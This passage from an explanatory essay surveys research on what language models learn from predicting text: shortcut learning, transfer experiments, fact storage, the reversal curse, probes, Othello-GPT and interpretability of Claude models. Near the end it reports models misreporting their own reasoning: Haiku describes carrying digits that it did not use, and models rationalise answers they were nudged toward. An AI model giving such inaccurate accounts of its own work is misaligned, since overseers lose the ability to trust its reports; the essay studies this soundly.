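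Liu and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of training, which arises because each adjustment uses a small random sample of text. They prove, under certain assumptions, that this randomness moves a network towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. In one of their examples, a network is given a string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and has to fill in one that is hidden. It can count the brackets, or it can combine many random features that happen to give the right answers. Both methods fill the gap perfectly, but counting is the flattest solution, and only counting helps with a new task, such as measuring how unbalanced another string is.

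This explanation is plausible for the artificial data, where networks can get very close to the lowest possible loss. It is much less certain for language models trained on real text, because Liu and colleagues couldn't get their loss that close to the minimum. Also, the bad network came from a training method designed specifically to produce it, so two models trained in the normal way might differ less.

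### A cheat on an easy puzzle

So far the argument has assumed that training gets close to the best predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a simple task on which it doesn't. The model receives a shuffled list of links between numbers, a start and a goal, and has to write out the path. Here is a small invented example:

```
links: 4→88  12→50  7→31  50→63  31→4  7→12
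start: 7   goal: 63
answer: 7 12 50 63
```

Two paths leave the start and never meet. The easy way to solve the puzzle is to work backwards from the goal: 63 comes after 50, 50 after 12, and 12 after 7.

During training, however, the model is given the correct earlier numbers when it predicts each one. Once it sees 12, it can find 50 by looking for the only link that begins with 12, and it can find 63 the same way. Only the first step, from 7 to 12, requires looking ahead to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this trick the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. Because the model can use the cheat for all the later numbers, predicting them no longer trains it to trace the path. It has to learn the whole method from predicting the first number, and if it gets any step of the method wrong, its prediction is no better than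 a guess.

The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 of these puzzles, including a large pretrained version of GPT-2. The networks learned the training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same size they did no better than picking a path at random, getting about 50% correct with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, away from the goal. When the networks had to write the path backwards, even small ones trained from scratch could solve the puzzle. So the networks were capable of solving it, but the order of the answer had kept them from learning how.

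The failure shows that training can miss a good predictor even when a simple one exists. It doesn't contradict the theorem about causal states, because a network that guesses the first step isn't a best predictor. Detective novels have a similar structure. After the detective has named the gardener, the model can predict his confession and arrest without having solved the case. Following the clues helps only when the model has to predict whom the detective will name. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models learn planning poorly from stories in general for this reason, but they didn't test it.

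It is unclear how far the result extends to current models. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the puzzle as a counterexample to the view that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. That seems right if the model must answer immediately, but a model that first writes out its reasoning could list the path backwards and then reverse it, and many recent models are trained to reason in writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan also got some networks to solve the easier puzzles by hiding the earlier numbers of the answer during training, which made the cheat impossible. In a related approach, several developers of open models now train them to predict a few tokens ahead. ML Frontiers reports that this clearly speeds up output, but that its benefit for what models learn is disputed.

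### The octopus and the limits of text

Even a perfect predictor of text would learn only what affects text. If most writers finish a certain sentence with the same mistake, the mistake is the best prediction. If two different accounts of the world would lead people to write exactly the same things, learning to predict text cannot reveal which account is true.

Sutskever argues that a model trained to predict human writing could surpass humans. He told the podcaster Patel that one could ask a sufficiently capable network what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. A model might combine facts that no single writer has put together. But its prediction of the wise person's answer would still have to come from clues in the text, and the training doesn't push it toward the right answer where all the writers are wrong.

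In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a more basic objection. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, taps the cable and becomes good at predicting the replies. It then cuts the cable and begins to answer in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other speaker, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus knows which words tend to follow "bear" and "stick", but not what these words refer to, so it can't work out a useful answer. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers want to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn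 meaning.

Borchmann replies that most words get their meaning from their relations to other words. Using "justice" correctly requires knowing how it connects with "law", "fairness" and "crime", and text is full of these connections. The argument is convincing for "justice" but weaker for a concrete word like "stick". Witold Mańczak, the linguist whose theory Borchmann defends, accepted that some words have to be understood without definitions, because otherwise all definitions would be circular.

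A better reply to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is that messages carry information about what caused them. The transformers in Shai and colleagues' experiment were trained only on the bits a process produced, but their internal activity came to track the process's hidden position. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model's training text includes accounts of bear attacks, instructions for making spears and descriptions of how wood breaks. Keeping track of which sticks would make good weapons would help a model predict that text, and the model could then use the same information to give useful advice, even with no physical experience of sticks.

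This doesn't refute Bender and Koller on meaning as they define it, since a model can track something without intending to talk about it. But knowledge in the sense used here requires only information that a model can use across tasks, and their argument doesn't rule that out. Their argument is most persuasive about things people rarely put into words, such as how "dyed" sounds or how a stick feels when it is about to snap. It applies less directly to the many current models trained on images as well as text.

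The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a model trained to predict text to learn some reusable structure, especially structure that helps it predict many different sentences. It doesn't guarantee any particular piece of knowledge, because that knowledge may improve prediction too little, training may produce a shortcut instead, or the model may store the information in a form that can't be used for other tasks.

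## Experiments on what carries over to new tasks

If predicting text leaves a model with reusable information, that information should help it learn new tasks. To test this, researchers take two networks of the same design, pretrain one, leave the other with random parameters, and then train both on the same new task. If the pretrained network learns faster or ends up performing better, something from pretraining has carried over. The first GPT paper made this comparison, and its pretrained network scored about 15 points higher.

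How much a pretrained network outperforms an untrained one on a new task depends on how much training data the task provides. An untrained network is unlikely to learn to sort remarks about software into praise and complaints from ten examples of each, but with a million it may learn all it needs and catch up. Equal performance therefore doesn't mean that pretraining taught the model nothing useful. Better performance can also be misleading, because the pretrained network may outperform the other simply by having already learned English.

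### When the untrained network keeps up

Balestriero and Huang (2024), in *For Perception Tasks*, compared networks with and without pretraining on tasks such as detecting sentiment, spam and toxic comments. They trained the pretrained networks further with LoRA, which saves computation by adjusting only a small number of added parameters. The networks without pretraining performed nearly as well and sometimes better, even when they had billions of parameters and only a few thousand training examples.

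Spam detection shows why this can happen. A network can probably learn from a few thousand labelled messages that words like "winner" and "free" are suspicious, and a filter that uses only such words will catch a lot of spam. When surface cues work this well, a pretrained model's high score is poor evidence that it learned anything relevant in pretraining.

The same two researchers and two colleagues later ran a wider comparison, with six models and 12 tasks. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Next Token Perception Score*, froze each pretrained network and trained only one simple layer on top of it, while the untrained copy could adjust all its parameters. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen2-1.5B:

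| Task | Pretrained and frozen | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 85.6% | 73.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.4% | 84.9% |
| Spam text messages | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Clickbait headlines | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Common-sense questions | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Emotions | 69.0% | 88.3% |
| Pairs of medical questions | 28.9% | 51.3% |

On film reviews, the pretrained network scored about ten points higher than the other network, even though it was frozen. This is good evidence that pretraining supplies usable information about sentiment, and it weakens the earlier conclusion for that task. On spam and clickbait, both networks were nearly perfect, which left little room for pretraining to improve the score. On common-sense questions, the two nearly tied because both scored barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

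Cheng and colleagues count the medical questions as a win for training from scratch, but five of the six untrained models scored exactly 51.5%, so they may well have given the same answer every time. The result for emotions is more convincing, though it doesn't show that pretraining leaves out emotions. The single layer could use only information that was simple to extract from the frozen network's average activity, and the network might have done much better if it had been trained further.

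Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by arguing that the features most useful for predicting the next token need not be the ones that separate the labels. They illustrate this with a simplified calculation on the first layer of a small model. The two directions in its activity that helped most with prediction grouped words by grammatical type, such as adjectives, but mixed joyful words with sad ones. Two directions fitted to the emotion labels separated the joyful words from the sad ones.

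### From reading to seeing

A harder test is whether pretraining on text helps with a task that isn't about text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They left some networks without pretraining for comparison. They then connected each network to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and trained the combination on a million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples, about two million of which included pictures.

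More text pretraining and larger models generally led to better answers about pictures. But a network without pretraining had to learn English from the instruction examples while it was learning about images, so its lower scores may reflect trouble understanding the questions more than the pictures.

A better comparison is between models trained on different kinds of text. Han and colleagues pretrained sixteen 3-billion-parameter models, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, such as code, law or food writing. The models that did best on tasks that involve counting objects or judging their positions in space were trained either on text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic papers, or on text rich in visual description, such as writing on art and food.

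The researchers then varied the proportions. Scores kept improving as the share of reasoning text rose to about 75%. Text describing what things look like also helped, but a small amount gave most of the benefit. In a finer search, the best mixture contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual text and averaged 32.7% on the picture questions, compared with 30.7% for the worst mixture. Because these differences are small and all experiments used the same random seed, the general trend is more believable than the exact proportions.

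Two larger models, each with 7 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, gave a similar result. The one trained on more code and mathematics scored 38.6% on pictures, while the one trained on a mixture chosen for language tasks scored 37.3%. The first model was also slightly better at language, so its lead on pictures could come from being better overall.

Han and colleagues conclude that reasoning learned from text carries over to images, while perception depends more on the vision encoder and training on images. Their best evidence is that reasoning text improved the harder visual tasks by similar amounts with three different vision encoders, but had no consistent effect on tasks such as reading text in an image. Their analysis of the models' explanations is less persuasive. As the share of code reasoning rose from 0% to 100%, the explanations became six times as long, but the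 proportion that another language model judged logically sound rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%.

The models may also have guessed from the wording of the questions. A model can guess the colour of a banana, for example, without seeing a picture. Han and colleagues acknowledge that models can "hack" visual tasks with language, and a model trained on more text should be better at this. Comparing each model's score with and without the image would show how much of its advantage depends on the image.

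Still, the pattern fits the drawing tests, in which language models arranged shapes better than they drew textures and exact outlines. Models seem to learn more from text about how to work out where things go than about what those things look like.

### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

A model can also take on a new task from instructions alone, with no further training. An untrained network would answer with random tokens, so comparing the model with one would be pointless. Researchers need different ways to rule out other explanations. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* describes an attempt to do this with constructed languages. The researchers explained the rules in English, gave no example sentences, and chose rules whose correct results look nothing like ordinary text.

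They count an output as evidence of "meaning-mediated abstraction" if the instruction's content explains it better than familiar patterns of words and letters do. They are arguing against the view that models only reproduce superficial patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together. They don't claim that a model that produces such outputs reasons or understands as people do.

One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. The models wrote three kinds of story: an ordinary one, an ordinary one after reading a list of the rare pairs, and one in a new language built from those pairs. If models just repeated whatever was in the prompt, the last two kinds would contain similar numbers of rare pairs.

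| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs listed | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with written reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The figures are the median share of all letter pairs in 50 stories, after the researchers cleaned up the outputs. Reading the list had a small effect, and the instruction to use it had a very large one. The prompts also differed in other ways, but simple repetition can't explain the result.

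In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb, marked with "-qw", to every verb. When also told that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs. This result is harder to explain by word patterns, since related verbs usually appear together in English.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future, while in the other, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copies a past-tense ending from the first language into the second therefore moves the event into the future. About 15 such rules applied at once. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but a model could do that by copying bits of the prompt.

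A second translation task removed this possibility by requiring answers in digits and punctuation that didn't appear in the prompt. Nearly every model scored much lower. With 1 being a match with the answer key, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with written reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Qwen3 sometimes produced a perfect translation, which shows that a model can follow these rules, but most of its translations contained errors.

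It is less clear how much of this ability comes from pretraining. Llama 3 was the only model without post-training, and it was generally the weakest. In the story experiment, it used rare pairs about as much when it had only read them as when it was supposed to use them. But it chose less similar verbs when told to, so pretraining alone may give a model some of the ability, and later training may make that ability easier to use. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

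### Facts that stay in their sentences

Following a new rule in a prompt is different from using a fact learned in training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied learned facts by inventing 100,000 people, so that no model could already have been trained on data about them. Each had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. One biography began "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

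They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. Then they trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach them what questions like "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" mean. They tested the models on the same questions about the other half. A model that could use its stored facts would only need to combine a familiar kind of question with a biography it had already learned.

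When each person had only one biography, the models memorised the text but mostly couldn't answer the questions. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 9.7%, some of which could be lucky guesses, because many of the employers were real companies based in New York. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that gave the same facts in different words, with the sentences in random order.

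Larger models and longer training didn't solve the problem. Measurements inside the models suggested that a model trained on varied wording stored the facts so that they were available as soon as it read the person's name, while a model trained on one wording tied them to the rest of the biography. Facts stored the second way can help predict the biography's next sentence, but a question about Anya Briar Forger contains her name without the biography sentences that would lead to the answer.

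Allen-Zhu and Li found two other ways to improve the models' answers. Mixing the questions into the training from the start gave 86.6% accuracy with a single biography per person. They also tried varying the biographies of only some people, whom they called celebrities, and the models became much better at answering questions about everybody else too. The models had apparently learned a more useful way to store facts in general.

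Allen-Zhu and Li report in a revised version of their paper that another group confirmed the results on Llama-7B, a larger model pretrained on real text. They also found much the same themselves with 20 million invented people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and treats enough variation in wording as crucial to real knowledge. Famous facts appear on the web in many wordings, so the problem should mainly affect obscure ones. Developers can reduce it by having a small model rewrite rare documents before pretraining.

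Varied wording doesn't remove every such limit. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they trained models further on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*. When asked for the name that matched a description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

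The way models learn to predict text may explain this. When the training text says "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", the model has to predict the film after seeing the name. It has to predict the name before seeing the film, so the sentence doesn't train it to name the director when given the film. A person who learned the sentence would normally see that it answers both what Barrington directed and who directed the film.

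Experiments with other training methods support this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversed task for GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, and 0% for Llama, which predicts from left to right. Further training with a modified method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. This also greatly improved results on reversed questions.

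These methods make the failure less common largely by training the model on the missing direction, so they are weak evidence that it has learned to infer "B is A" from "A is B". More ordinary text may not be enough either. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

### Does drawing teach a model to see?

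Some newer models can both interpret and generate images, so researchers can test whether training on one improves the other. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to answer questions about images, to generate images, or to do both. The models took in and produced raw pixels, so none of their visual knowledge came from a separately trained image network.

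The results depended on which parts of the network image understanding and image generation shared. When both used all the same parameters, learning to generate images slightly improved understanding (from 60.7 to 61.8 on tests of visual detail and space, for example), but the generated images got worse. When all image processing had its own new set of parameters, understanding got worse and the generated images improved. The best compromise kept understanding in the language network and gave generation separate parameters. That version was also trained to reconstruct partly hidden images, so its success may not be due to the layout alone.

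Wu and colleagues used this layout to study geometry. They trained one version of a model to solve problems and another to also generate and edit diagrams. They gave a third version the same diagrams but had it describe them in words, to check whether the extra material alone could explain any gain.

| Training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems | 59.9 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 71.8 | 66.1 |
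| Solving and describing diagrams | 63.6 | 73.9 | 59.1 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| Solving and drawing diagrams | 65.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 74.3 | 69.1 |

Training the model to draw diagrams raised its average score by three points, and training it to describe the same diagrams raised it by half as much. So about half of the gain from drawing could come from seeing more geometry. The other half is modest evidence that drawing a figure teaches the model something about its structure that describing it doesn't, though the version trained to describe diagrams did best on PGPS9K.

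Wu and colleagues also trained models to convert pictures into SVG code and SVG code into pictures. Learning both directions raised the score for writing code from 80.6 to 81.7 and the score for producing pictures from 80.2 to 86.5. It also made the model better at answering questions about what SVG code would look like, without seeing the picture. In a third experiment, on three-dimensional space, joint training improved understanding on eight of nine tests, with an average gain of about two points. Generating images can therefore improve understanding when the two tasks need the same information, but the gains so far are small.

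### What a demonstration would have missed

A model trained on one version of Anya Briar Forger's biography and a model trained on five could both have recited it without a mistake. If Allen-Zhu and Li had published only that recitation, readers would have credited both models with knowing where she was born. Only testing the models with questions revealed the difference between them. A claim that a model has knowledge is a prediction about how it will perform on tasks other than the one demonstrated, and a transfer experiment tests that prediction directly.

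Transfer experiments can also trace an ability to its source if the researchers control the training. Nobody outside OpenAI could determine how much TikZ files, descriptions of animals or other training data contributed to GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn. Han and colleagues could identify which kinds of text helped with pictures because they had chosen the training text. Researchers could study the unicorn in the same way by pretraining several copies of a model on the same TikZ code and removing everything about animals from the rest of the text for some copies. If the copies trained on text about animals were much better at putting the horn on the head, their advantage would have to come from that text.

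## Measuring and changing internal representations

Transfer experiments like the one with Anya Briar Forger compare models by their outputs. Researchers can also study the numbers inside a model, either by trying to read a property from them or by changing them and seeing how the output changes. A claim that a model represents something needs both kinds of evidence.

### Reading a property off the numbers

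The usual tool for reading is a probing classifier, or probe, which is a small model trained on the internal activity of a larger one. To look for approval, a researcher could run 5,000 labelled remarks about software through a language model, leave its parameters alone, and save the list h for the last token at one layer. She would then fit a list of weights w and a number b so that

P(praise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

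comes out high for praise and low for complaints, and check the result on new remarks. If the probe does well, the activity at that layer differs systematically between the two.

But the probe is also trained, so it may have learned the answer itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word with its part of speech. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might always be number 17, and trained probes to predict those labels. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with each word.

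A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum as in the formula above, got about 97% of the real labels right and about 71% of the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer also got about 97% of the real labels right, but it got about 93% of the random ones. A probe that can memorise that many random labels could also have memorised most words' parts of speech, so its 97% is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents them.

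Researchers can also test a probe on material very different from its training data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does this to find out whether models separate grammatical text from likely text. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but the mistake is common, so a good predictor of text shouldn't treat it as very improbable. Wang, Qiu and colleagues damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. For example, "What is his usual food, Nelly?" became "What his , Nelly?" A linear probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the model's activations at the last token.

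On established grammar tests, which contain much subtler errors, the probe generally did better than the model's own probabilities. It also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe trained on English scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the probabilities. For Chinese, the figures were 67% and 58%. The probabilities did better than the probe when both sentences were grammatical but one described something implausible, so the probe wasn't responding to everything that makes a sentence odd.

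This is good evidence that the models have information about grammaticality beyond how likely a sentence is. But Wang and colleagues only measured the models' internal activity without changing it, so they can't tell whether the models use this information to generate text.

### Changing the numbers

A pattern that a probe can read might be a by-product that no later layer uses. Researchers can test this with an intervention, which alters the pattern while the model runs. If a researcher changes the pattern for praise into the pattern for complaint and the model then predicts two stars instead of five, later computation must depend on that pattern. The researcher also needs to compare this effect with that of random changes of the same size, because a large enough change to the model's activity will disrupt almost any output.

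The best direction for reading a property is not always the right one for changing it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe's weights and a change added to the model's activity are different mathematical objects, even though programs store both as lists of numbers of the same length. In an invented example where the activity is just two numbers, praise moves it by (1, 1) and politeness moves it by (0, 1). The best probe for praise uses only the first number, which politeness doesn't affect, so its weights are (1, 0). But adding (1, 0) to the activity adds praise and subtracts politeness, so a researcher who used the probe's weights as the change would make the remark more favourable but also ruder.

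### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known example of both methods uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the legal moves from a list of earlier ones requires keeping track of the discs' colours.

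In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares such as C5 or F4. The model had to predict the next square without ever receiving a board, the rules or the colours of the discs. Its top prediction was legal 99.99% of the time. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. It still almost never made an illegal move in such games, which it can't have memorised.

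The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. Hewitt and Liang had warned that probes with a hidden layer can learn a task themselves. But the same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on a copy of the network with random parameters, so the probe could not have been working out the board by itself.

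To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, the researchers took a position partway through a game, adjusted the model's activity until the probe decoded a different colour for one disc, and then ran the remaining layers. Suppose A4 is empty, the opponent has discs on B4 and C4, and the player to move has one on D4. Playing A4 is legal because it traps the opponent's two discs. If an edit turns B4 into the player's own disc, A4 no longer traps anything in that row. A model that uses the board representation should then stop predicting A4, unless another line makes the move legal.

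Othello-GPT's behavior was generally consistent with this reasoning. The edit reduced the average difference between its predictions and the legal moves on the altered board from 2.68 moves to 0.12. It also worked for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. The model's predictions for those boards can't have come from recalling similar positions in training, because training included none.

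Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler code in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so it is more convenient for it to track whether a disc belongs to the player to move than whether it is black. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right on about 99% of squares. The earlier linear probes had failed because of how colour relates to ownership. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then

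colour = m × t, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

A linear probe can add m and t but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if both numbers are available. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong description of what the model tracks. The researchers could also now edit the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activity.

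A later interim report, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), describes how individual units in Othello-GPT update its internal representation of the board. One unit became active when a player had just played A4 while B4 and C4 were occupied, and it then marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule didn't carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The report tentatively concludes that the model has many such local rules and no general procedure for flipping discs, though the evidence doesn't rule one out.

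The model still tracks and uses the board, but this finding limits what else we should conclude it has learned. Somebody who had learned the rule about trapped discs could play on a ten-by-ten board straight away, while rules about particular squares would be of little help there.

### What would make it a representation?

Philosophers have long asked when an internal state is about something. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, review their answers and argue that correlation isn't enough. Philosophers usually add a third requirement to the two used so far, information and use: it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

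Jerry Fodor showed why the last requirement is hard to meet. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, we might say that it represents dogs. But a horse in bad light may cause it too. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in bad light", and the person who sees the horse has made no mistake. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tried to solve the problem by arguing, roughly, that the state represents dogs because its function is to respond to dogs, and that it has this function because of evolution or development.

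Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment is a problem for this solution. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a living person. The copy has no history, so on a strict version of the theory its brain states represent nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts this for the copy's first moments, but argues that its states can acquire functions once it starts learning from its successes and failures. His version is useful for language models, which haven't evolved but have been trained.

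The board in Othello-GPT clearly meets the first two requirements, because probes can read it and edits to it change the predicted moves. The edits are also some evidence for the third. After an edit, the activity marks B4 as the player's own disc when the moves played put an opponent's disc there, and the model then predicts moves that are illegal in the real game, as a player with a mistaken belief about the board would. But the researchers caused this mistake, so a better test would take the rare illegal moves that the model predicts without any edit and check whether the internal board is wrong in just the way that would make each move legal.

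Fodor's problem also arises for Othello-GPT. The model has only received lists of moves, so its pattern for B4 might represent a disc or a certain kind of list. In legal games, the two always occur together. Training gives a reason to prefer the disc. Many different lists lead to the same board with the same player to move, and in games of random legal moves, all of these lists have the same possible futures. They belong to what Shalizi and Crutchfield call one causal state, so distinguishing them doesn't improve prediction. The pattern is useful because it tracks the position of the discs, which these lists have in common.

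On Shea's account, that is probably enough for the pattern to represent the board. Othello-GPT may still lack knowledge of the board, because knowledge as defined earlier has to be usable across different tasks, and this model has only one.

### A planned rhyme and a misdescribed sum

Anthropic has studied several chat-assistant tasks in its Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), its researchers broke the activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to something recognisable, and traced how the features affected one another.

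In one experiment, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", which doesn't rhyme. Making the same changes at other tokens had no such effect. The model had evidently chosen a rhyme in advance and fitted the line to it, even though it produces one token at a time. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models that parallel those in Haiku.

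In another experiment, Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed only the last digit, which is 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. The only number that fits both is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, the explanation it generated was the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method correctly explains why the answer is 95, but the model hadn't used it.

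The mismatch makes sense given how models learn. Pretraining text contains many explanations of carrying the 1, so a model learns to write them. Training also rewards a model for getting sums right, whatever method it uses, and nothing requires that method to match the explanation.

The same could easily happen with jokes. When a model explains that "dyed a little inside" plays on "died", the explanation is evidence that the model had information about both words while writing it, but doesn't show that the model used this information when it first classified the sentence as a pun. It may have recognised a familiar pattern and worked out the two words only when asked to explain. GPT-5.1 rejected many more false puns when it had to give both words and their meanings, which suggests that explaining can involve new computation as well as reporting earlier computation.

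A model can also make its explanation fit an answer. *What's the plan?* cites experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The explanation of "tendency to wyvern" as a play on "wizen" may be another example, since a model that has already answered "pun" has to come up with one.

People also invent accounts of their own mental processes. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) points to well-documented cases. People can still understand a joke even if they misdescribe how they understood it. We should treat an explanation as evidence of what its writer can work out about a joke, and use other methods to find out what happened when they read it.

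### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), the paper Dehaene and Naccache were commenting on, describes an attempt to find the concepts a model could report at a given moment, whether or not it reports them. The experiments mostly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts by calculating how a tiny change to the activity at one layer would affect the last layer, both at the same token and at all later ones. For each layer, it averages these effects over a thousand texts to get a single table of numbers, J. To read an activity list h, the lens computes

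scores = W · norm(J h),

where "norm" is a standard rescaling and W contains the model's stored weights for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that this activity tends to make the model say sooner or later. Averaging matters because it separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever the activity happens to do in one particular text.

When Sonnet processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activity and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time.

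To test whether the pattern for "ant" simply contains some of the pattern for "6", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

They also tested whether different tasks use the same pattern. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, they replaced the model's internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and all three answers changed to fit China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Failures were more common where the original concept had been only weakly active. This is the most direct evidence so far for the demanding claim that a model has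 information it can use across tasks, though the swap often failed.

Another experiment shows that a model can contain information but use it only for some tasks. Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
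| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with an added French sentence switches language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so a researcher who only read the activity would have concluded that the model used it in all of them. But the model must have relied on other information about the language to continue the passage. Much of what a probe finds may likewise go unused. When the researchers built patterns for unspoken concepts like "spider" without using the lens, only about 10% to 15% of each pattern's variance lay along the lens's directions. Yet swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of questions, while swapping the rest changed it on 28%.

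The lens has several limitations, most of which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. It can find only concepts named by a single token. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are active but not how the model connects them. Some of its readings make no sense to people. It also finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, which may be due to the model or to a flaw in the method. The researchers compare what the patterns do to a "global workspace", from a theory of how the brain makes information widely available, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) argue that the lens favours directions whose effects are strong and consistent across contexts, but they remain agnostic about whether this is related to a workspace.

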